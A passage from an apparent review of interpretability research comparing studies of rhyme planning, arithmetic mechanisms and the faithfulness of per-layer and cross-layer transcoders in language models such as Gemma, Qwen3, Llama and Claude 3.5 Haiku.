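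A simpler explanation for the change of article may be that the steering vector contains only the difference between "a" and "an" and nothing about the noun, since every pair has one noun that takes each article. A small experiment on Gemma 3 27B tested the same possibility for verbs. After "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the answer should begin "Now there are 3". When the team steered the question towards an answer of 1, the model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". On this question, the vector must have carried information about the number and not just the verb. But the effect was unusually strong here. Over all the test questions, steering changed 3 to 1 only about 9 per cent of the time and never changed 1 to 3.

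### Information present and information used

Hanna and Ameisen's story probes showed that a model's internal state can contain information that has little effect on what it writes. The line break comes right after the rhyme word, or after a comma that follows it, so attention may copy some of the word's sound to the line break even if no later step uses it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, would detect that sound whether or not the model used it.

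In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed and changed the internal states of 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 series, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break, and tested the probes on 200 other couplets. Probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did much better in couplets, especially when reading the model's state at the first line's rhyme word and at the line break.

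To see what was special about the line break, Ma and Rui compared the probe's accuracy there with its accuracy one token later. In Gemma 3, the largest gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The gap was indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each series. From the probe results alone, large models in general would seem to store their rhyme at the line break.

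The second test was activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength, and the copied state is one the model itself produced. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts with different rhyme words. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", and its pair had "fear" in place of "fright". They ran the "fright" prompt but replaced one token's state with the state from the "fear" prompt. A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

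The table shows how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme when all layers were patched at once. Each percentage is based on 100 lines.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76% | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37, 78, 90, 85% | 1, 0, 0, 67% |
| Llama 3 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59, 87, 79, 75% | 2, 0, 0, 2% |

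Only Gemma-3-27B responded to patching at the line break. The contrast is clearest with Qwen3-32B, where a probe can read the coming rhyme from the line break, but replacing the whole state there produced the new rhyme in only one line out of 100. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B continue to rely on the rhyme word itself while writing the second line.

Patching single layers of Gemma-3-27B shows at which layers the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break, a move Ma and Rui call a handoff. In the early layers, a patch at the rhyme word changes the rhyme and a patch at the line break doesn't. Around layer 30 of 62, this reverses. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where patching produces the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). After that point, patches at the rhyme word come too late to change the rhyme, because the model has already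 copied the information to the line break.

These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. The interval allows for this variation, but with so few pairs it is itself rough. A second experiment strengthens the finding. Ma and Rui built steering vectors from 100 prompts for each of ten rhymes, much as Maar and colleagues had done. Steering at the line break produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

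Disruption can't explain the patching results either. When Ma and Rui replaced the rhyme word's state with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, the second line almost never switched to the other rhyme.

Patching shows that Gemma-3-27B can take its rhyme from the line break when someone puts a different rhyme there, but the researchers acknowledge that the model might not depend on that position otherwise. The blocked-attention experiment suggests that it doesn't depend on it completely, since the model still rhymed well without access to the line break. The patching test also can't show whether the rhyme influences how a line begins, because both prompts already contain the first few words of the second line.

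### The attention heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. The top head gives about 99 per cent of its attention to that word.

Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together did almost nothing. Patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. To isolate the route more strictly, Ma and Rui then changed only the rhyme word, recorded what the five heads passed to the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, or 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen heads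 and the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

The 90 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds because it comes from the same five pairs of prompts. Adding more heads didn't raise the rate and eventually lowered it, to 32 per cent with 15 heads. The model might use different heads for other rhymes.

Maar and colleagues studied the next stage, in which the rhyme affects the words of the second line, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the line break and looked for points where this changed the next word. In one couplet, the model was about to write "every trick" and steering made "sun and rain" more likely. They then ran the model without steering but gave two attention heads their outputs from the steered run. This recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the change in the model's preference in the four couplets they examined. The two heads attend to the end of the first line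 throughout the second line, but usually affect the next word only near the end.

Together, these findings suggest a route from the rhyme word to the line break and then to the second line. They come from different models, though, so nobody has traced the whole route in a single model. A standard attribution graph wouldn't explain why these heads attended to the positions they did.

### The same test on a smaller Gemma

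Jacopin used patching to check whether the transcoders had caused the negative results at the line break in small models. Each prompt for Gemma 2 2B had three lines, and the third opened a new couplet. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of that line. If they had differed more, a patch could have changed the rhyme by bringing in the other poem's subject.

Jacopin replaced the state at the line break in every layer and had the model write the fourth line. The other prompt's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a success rate of 1.4 per cent.

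The patched states did differ, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the line break contained some information about the word before it. The patch had a small effect on the text. The fourth line opened with the last word of the other prompt's third line 33 times, compared with four times without the patch, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed.

A missed feature can't explain this result, so Jacopin's earlier failure to steer from the line break is much more convincing for this model. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these prompts for the same test. The patching result doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, such as at the rhyme word or partway through the line.

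### Comparing the planning studies

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different positions and used different standards.

| Study | Models | Position tested | What counted as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Every token in one poem, then the line break | Features for a later word change the ending and the words before it | Yes, at the line break; the injected word ended the line in 70% of 25 poems |
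| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Tokens before the rhyme | A feature for a later word affects that word and the words leading to it | None found in one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Rhyme features change the ending, and the new wording makes that ending easier to reach | Ending changed in about 40% of lines at best; little sign that the wording helped |
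| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme word and line break | Steering changes the rhyme family, and the wording alone favours that family | Both in all models; strong effect at the line break in two |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Tokens around the line break | A copied state changes the rhyme family | At the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin, with features | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Every token | Features at the line break redirect the rhyme | Effective only at or next to the final token |
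| Jacopin, with patching | Gemma 2 2B | Line break | A copied state changes the rhyme | No detectable effect |

The definitions of planning differ most in whether a model must represent a sound or a specific word. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning if it represents a rhyme family early and uses it to shape the line. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the later word. A model that carries "-ight" forward and chooses between "night" and "light" only at the end of the line could meet the first definition but not the second. Carrying a sound forward is also a much smaller achievement than choosing a word, since it leaves the meaning of the line open.

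Token position causes a similar misunderstanding. The claim that planning is universal rests mainly on steering at the rhyme word, where the sound is present as soon as the model reads the word. Ma and Rui used a stricter test, which checks whether the model has moved the rhyme information to the line break. Their finding on this for Gemma 3 27B agrees with that of Maar and colleagues.

An apparent conflict over Gemma 2 2B also comes from differences in where the studies intervened and what they counted as success. Jacopin had reported that neither average-difference vectors nor patching could redirect this model to a target rhyme word, although such vectors worked in every model Maar and colleagues tested. Jacopin intervened at the last token before the missing word and tried to produce one particular word, while Maar and colleagues steered an earlier token towards any word in a rhyme family.

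The disagreement about backward planning in Qwen3 is at least partly factual. Maar and colleagues found that wording favoured the rhyme in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models of the sizes in which Hanna and Ameisen had found little sign of this. Both could be right if the wording helps only slightly. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during their test, and strong steering could hide a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so even a small effect could lift the result above chance. Running both tests on the same lines would settle this.

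Size alone doesn't explain why only some models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't, at least in the tests so far. Something about the training or design of particular Gemma models must also matter, but Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

Gemma 3 27B is the open model most relevant to the claim about Haiku. It keeps its rhyme information in the same place, and it responded to steering between "night" and "light", though only from one opening line. Patching the state at its line break between many pairs of couplets that share a rhyme sound but end in different words would show more directly whether that state contains a word or only a sound.

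## Adding numbers and comparing years

Unlike Haiku's rhyming graph, Anthropic's graph of an addition problem could be compared with independent descriptions of how models do the task. By the time Anthropic published it, other researchers had used different methods to describe how models add, and the descriptions don't obviously agree.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In Anthropic's attribution graph, separate paths compute different properties of the sum. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds features for sums near 92. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

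Anthropic calls the "6 + 9" unit a lookup table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. To see what such features do, the team plotted each one's activation on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and the "6 + 9" feature as a regular grid of points.

When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate remained and Haiku answered 98. That answer is consistent with adding 9 to 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence for separate paths than for Haiku reading entries from a table.

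A feature swap in another context is more convincing. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to supply the year. Volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959, in 1995. When the team replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", Haiku wrote 1998, which ends in 8 as predicted.

Anthropic also explains why a network might need such entries. Write $p(a,b)$ for a feature's total input, which has to pass the feature's threshold, when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. Each number makes its own contribution, so

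$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But then at least one total on the right also passes the threshold, and the feature is wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate step, and the lookup features provide it.

### Numbers on a helix

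Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. In these models, part of the internal state for a number grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A point that circles while it climbs traces a helix, so they modelled the state for the number $a$ as

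$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's states and each period $T$ contributes one cosine and one sine. They propose that the models add by rotation, a method known as the Clock algorithm.

The last digit of 36 + 59 shows how this works. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is 36 degrees, so 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 5 lies at 180 degrees. The same rule works for every pair of digits, so the model needs no entry for "6 + 9". On the circle with period 100, 36 lies at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4. These angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95, which is the whole answer. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles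 with shorter periods help to tell such neighbours apart.

A network could carry out the rotation with the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 216 and 324 degrees, the right-hand side is about $(-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59)$, or −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Calculating it requires multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running a problem with a different first number, replacing the state at that number, and measuring how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer for each method, it rose by 8.34 with the true state, 7.21 with the fitted helix, and 6.13 with a standard statistical summary of the state that had as many dimensions as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use these periodic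 patterns when they add.

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum at the last token, but they couldn't isolate the step that builds it. This helix also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already described two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, differently. They also studied two Llama 3 models, and they looked at individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The team matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Each neuron slightly raises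 the scores of answers that fit its rule. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguishes it from both an algorithm and a store of memorised answers.

They tested this by disabling all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It fell by less on other problems.

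These results don't rule out the helix. Nikankin and colleagues chose the rules by looking at activation patterns, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap passed a threshold of 0.6. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, as the helix account requires. They accept that periodic features play a part but call them only a partial view. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in three Llama models largely keep the same rules when a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division.

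Haiku's graph looks much more like the bag of heuristics than the helix. Anthropic says so too, and borrowed its plot style from the neuron study.

### How a transcoder can break up a circle

In the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen treat the missing helix as a limitation of the method. They write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its shape. Ameisen helped develop the method, so this assessment is not entirely an outside one.

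*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests how a circle can get split into many features. It describes sparse autoencoders trained on points on a circle. Two coordinates would describe every point, but the autoencoders could lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with many features, each active on a short arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar tiling for years and days of the week, and concludes that the features capture the geometry only as a whole group. Transcoder training also penalizes active features, so tiling can lower the loss there too. The "6 + 9" feature in an attribution graph could be one such tile, and the graph would not show that it belongs to a circle.

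The joint report also distinguishes an "execution trace" from an algorithm. A graph shows how the model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how it computes $x + y$. Researchers found the helix by comparing many numbers at once. For addition, Anthropic had already gone beyond a single trace by plotting features over 10,000 problems and studying the fixed weights between those features. This produced a more general version of the same graph, but it still contained lookup features. More prompts alone therefore don't recover the circle. The report suggests merging graphs from many prompts or training new substitutes that preserve the relationships between inputs.

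Anthropic replies that its view and the helix account are complementary, since one starts from representations and the other from computational steps. On this reading, its features are high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. Anthropic concedes that these features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important periodic ones may be artefacts. It also points to features that waves describe poorly, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

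The two views are compatible if the lookup features read digits from the helix and pass on their sum. They conflict if the model computes the sum by rotation, because the table entries would then exist only in the transcoder. Damaging the model's own neurons could help distinguish these cases. If a neuron stores the entry for "6 + 9", removing it should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 37 + 58, although both sums end in 5. If the neurons rotate a circle together, removing some of them should make answers less precise for many pairs of digits. Suppressing a transcoder feature can't settle the question, because a "6 + 9" feature is inactive on other pairs and suppressing it would change nothing there.

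### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons that write strongly to the directions carrying the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting every other MLP neuron in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent.

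The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron activates periodically and writes to the circle with the same period. No single neuron supplies the answer. When the model works out the time four hours after 18:00, each neuron in the period-5 group pushes in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the two numbers. The pushes add up to an arrow pointing at 2 on the period-5 circle, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their periods.

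Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected if these neurons sharpen a shared estimate. The effect was not limited to particular pairs of numbers, which favours the helix account over a lookup table.

The same neurons look like heuristics when examined one at a time. One of them responds to whether the starting hour is a multiple of five and to whether the number of added hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five, and multiplies the two signals. A rule can describe each neuron even though the group's combined output can be read as an angle. For Llama, then, the two descriptions are compatible, but "bag" understates how well the rules fit together.

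A transcoder feature computes only one weighted sum, which prevents it from detecting "the sum is 5". A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums, so it doesn't have this restriction. Some lookup features in graphs of models like Llama may therefore be steps that the transcoder needs but the model doesn't. This objection may not extend to Haiku, because Anthropic describes the neurons of its own models as having the same restriction.

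Feucht and colleagues also show that the mechanism is general, which could not be established from a single trace. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the team copied the relevant part of the state from month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. But steering the periodic patterns required a strength of ten, so other parts of the model probably contribute. The team may also have missed neurons with long periods.

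*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for these neurons in public per-layer transcoders. In three of them, most of the features that write to the sum's directions match one of the 28 neurons and have similar grid patterns. Removing the matching features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. A weaker set of features, which the paper describes as an artefact of training, matches the neurons less well. These transcoders evidently kept much of the periodic structure, so "shatter" is too strong a word for them. Someone reading a graph for one problem would still see separate features and have to compare many problems to notice the periods.

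None of this establishes how Haiku adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic representations emerge in models trained on addition from scratch. When a number fits in one token, several strategies work, and which representation develops depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Even one model may use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) says this of a related task, and notes that its tests can't identify a unique algorithm.

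### Later years in GPT-2

Attribution-graph claims can also be checked against a known mechanism for comparing two years. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this ability to MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later years.

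Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a cross-layer transcoder finds the same mechanism. The team trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, an average of 79 of which were active per token. They drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and picked the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. Then they ran about 100 prompts with other starting years and measured how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of every possible ending.

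The graph recovered the general outline of the 2023 circuit. Most of the graph's features lie on a route from the "11" token to the final position, and the most influential ones favour large numbers. The details are less tidy than in the 2023 circuit.

| Feature | Starting years | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad "greater than" | Nearly any | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| Narrow "greater than" | 06 to 14 | From 10 to about 30 |
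| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low numbers, including wrong answers |

The broad feature shows the risk of generalising from one trace. On the 1711 prompt, it looks like a detector for years after 11, but its direct effect hardly depends on the starting year, so it would also promote 62 after 1790. GPT-2 would need many of the narrow features to cover the century. Goodfire compares these to special-case lookups and notes that they resemble Haiku's addition features.

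The parity feature has no clear counterpart in the 2023 circuit. In ordinary text it is active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, but the study doesn't test this by intervention.

Goodfire concludes that the transcoder found relevant, interpretable parts of the mechanism without the laborious experiments behind the original circuit, though the picture is "somewhat less clean". Some features also behaved differently in the year prompts than in the texts that activate them most. The team suspects that measuring direct effects misses the effects features have through other features. They also think selecting features over many prompts, as the 2023 study did, might remove the distracting features and leave a circuit closer to the original.

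## When the substitute skips steps the model takes

Goodfire checked its GPT-2 graph against a circuit that other researchers had found in 2023. That circuit was also inferred, so a mismatch could mean that either one is wrong. Researchers can avoid this doubt by using a small network whose mechanism they chose themselves. If a transcoder then produces the right outputs through a different mechanism, they know that the transcoder is wrong.

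### A transcoder that memorises an example

Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* why this problem became serious when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder only has to describe an internal state accurately and readably. A transcoder also has to compute its output the way the model does, and different algorithms can produce the same output, just as many algorithms can sort the same list. Olah thinks there is some protection because a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, and two sorting algorithms that held the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

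His example is a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network needs two neurons for each input. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data recovered the two neurons per input almost exactly.

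Olah then made one example recur throughout the training data: $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that is active on $p$ and writes $p$ as its output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. The network has no such unit and treats $p$ like any other input. But the new feature lets the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The features for the three separate inputs shifted so that they stayed inactive on $p$. Olah calls the new feature a datapoint feature. How strongly such features formed depended on the product of how often $p$ recurred and how heavily training penalised active features.

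The feature and the network respond differently to a small change in $p$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, so that the feature outputs exactly (1, 1, 1) for the first three positions of $p$. If the second input drops to 0.9, the network outputs (1, 0.9, 1). The feature by itself outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it combines three inputs that the network processes separately.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and a network this simple can't show how often language models' transcoders have the same fault. But the conditions for it are common, because training text contains many repeated passages and transcoder training always penalises activity in some way.

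### Two steps turned into one

Olah's transcoder replaced a single layer, so it could compute that layer's output in the wrong way but could not skip layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip them, because a feature that reads from the first layer can write to the output of the fifth. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a handmade network to show how this can go wrong.

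The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which reads those four:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and h is also 1. The other two sums are negative, so f and g are 0. The second layer gives i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means true. Changing c to 1 makes it equal to d, so h drops to 0 and i becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The network therefore works in two steps, computing the XORs first and then the AND.

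The team trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and each writes the correct values for both layers, including i. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the outputs that don't apply.

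A single weighted sum can recognise one of the true combinations. For the input above, a − b − c + d is 4, and for every other input it is at most 2. A feature with a threshold of 3 would therefore detect this input without computing either XOR. A graph built from such features would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, as though the network had memorised a table.

The per-layer transcoder (PLT) that the team trained for comparison was also perfectly accurate, but it kept both steps. Its second-layer features took only e, f, g and h as input and were active only when the whole expression was true.

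The CLT skipped a step despite the developers' two precautions, broad training data and matching every layer. It was trained on every possible input and matched both layers exactly. Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms doesn't resolve the problem either, because the CLT reproduces the state after every step but computes the second state from the original inputs instead of from the first state.

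The usual measures of a graph's quality would also fail to detect the fault, because they are based on how much of the graph depends on error nodes, and a perfect reconstruction leaves no errors.

Erasing e and h from the residual stream between the two layers would expose the skipped step. The network's second neuron would receive 0 − 1, and i would fall to 0. In the CLT's account, i would stay at 1 because a first-layer feature has already written it.

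The toy network makes this kind of shortcut unusually easy because its expression has only two XORs and is true for just four combinations. With ten XORs, it would be true for 1,024, while the two-step network would need only 21 neurons. The team acknowledges that lookup tables may be impractical when there are many possible inputs, which would make a CLT more likely to keep the real steps. Olah's example suggests an exception, since a combination that recurs often enough can get its own feature even when most combinations can't.

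### Why training favours the shortcut

Anthropic had a good reason to let features write to several layers: it wanted to remove duplicate features while still showing how concepts combine. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, published before Anthropic's attribution graphs, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) described a hypothetical model in which two concepts combine to form a third. Because the concepts persist from layer to layer, separate dictionaries for each layer would represent them with 13 features. An ideal cross-layer dictionary would need only three and would still show the first two producing the third. They also warned that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

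The CLT's loss doesn't distinguish between a copy and a step. Its sparsity penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses the length of that vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{9} = 3$$

If nine separate features each wrote a vector of length 1 to their own layer, the lengths would add up to 9. At equal activation, the penalty is therefore about three units for the single feature and nine for the separate features.

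The tanh function in the loss widens the gap, because it levels off near one. If the activation and the constant $c$ are both 1, the single feature's penalty is tanh(3), or 0.995, while the nine features' total penalty is 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. Once a feature is strongly active, more decoder vectors add almost nothing to its penalty. Some CLTs instead use a TopK rule, which fixes the number of active features and does not penalize additional decoder vectors.

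This creates an incentive during training to move computation into early features. A late feature that reads an intermediate result adds to the penalty, while an early feature that is already active can often write the same output with a much smaller increase in the penalty. The argument doesn't show how often CLTs replace late features this way, since an early feature can do so only if it can predict the late layer's output from early information.

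### Which layers do the work in real models

The same team looked for signs of the shortcut in two language models. For GPT-2 small, it trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 features per layer. It trained the PLTs jointly so that both kinds of transcoder could distribute their active features across layers. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones, and the last layers had very few.

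For Gemma-2-2B, the team used Google DeepMind's PLTs and the public CLT that Hanna and Piotrowski had trained. It drew graphs for several dozen prompts, divided equally between memorised passages, handwritten prompts and sentences from the internet, then added up the positive contributions to the most likely next word, layer by layer. The total rose steadily from the first layer to the last with the PLTs, but with the CLT nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

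These patterns fit the prediction but don't prove it. If a model detects "Copenhagen" in an early layer and only repeats it in later ones, a CLT should attribute the detection to the early layer. This measurement can't distinguish a feature that persists in the model for ten layers from one that bypasses nine of the model's steps.

Larger models don't show the GPT-2 pattern so clearly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. One had 360 active features for each token and could distribute them freely across layers. It used the most in layer 16, averaging 14.4, and only 0.9 in the last layer. A second CLT, trained with a penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, also peaked in layer 16. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, so features mostly went where the errors were largest.

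Early layers still got more features than their small errors would justify, such as 13.8 in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues link this surplus to the ease of writing to later layers. They also note that early features partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers, which therefore have few features of their own.

In the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, contributors describe another profile, in which the number of active features generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. So CLTs do not always have a strong concentration of active features in the first layer. All three accounts report few active features in the final layers, a pattern that is easier to explain by early features doing the work of later layers. None of these profiles shows whether a CLT has skipped a particular step, because a layer can have many active features and still lack the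 one for that step.

### A licence text explained in two ways

The MIT licence, a short legal notice attached to much software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B has evidently memorised the phrase, since it predicts "sell" with almost 100 per cent probability. The team drew a graph of this prediction with each kind of transcoder.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "bake". The verb-list features receive input from the verbs in the licence, and the "sell" features receive input from a larger circuit that detects "and/or" and the software-licence setting. A few direct links from words in the licence look like memorisation. The team interprets this to mean that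 general grammar always operates and that memorised information corrects its prediction.

The CLT graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list. But both connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The team found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Someone who had only this graph would conclude that Gemma retrieves the sentence from memory without using grammar.

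The two accounts differ about what Gemma would do with a licence it had never seen, so the team wrote an imaginary one with a similar list of verbs. The verb-list features were active there too. Setting these features to −0.7 times their activation changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing" in the imaginary one. The team also had a language model write 20 sentences with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected place in 11 of the first 20 and in none of the others.

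So the verb-list features are not specific to the licence, and a CLT that folded them into a "MIT licence" feature would lose that generality. The modest steering strength also supports this reading. But 11 out of 20 is a low rate for features that are supposed to represent a general rule, and steering can't show how much Gemma relies on the rule when it recites the real licence.

### Which transcoder is in error

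Nobody knows how Gemma itself completes the licence. The team accepts that the CLT could be right here, and that the PLT may show structure the model doesn't use. Comparing two substitutes can show that at least one is misleading, but it can't show which one.

PLTs can make errors. Olah's datapoint feature appeared in a single-layer transcoder. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how well such a transcoder recovers known units from a model that handles real language. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once, which made the neurons much easier to interpret than usual. They then trained a transcoder for the middle layer with 8,192 features and the same limit of eight active at once.

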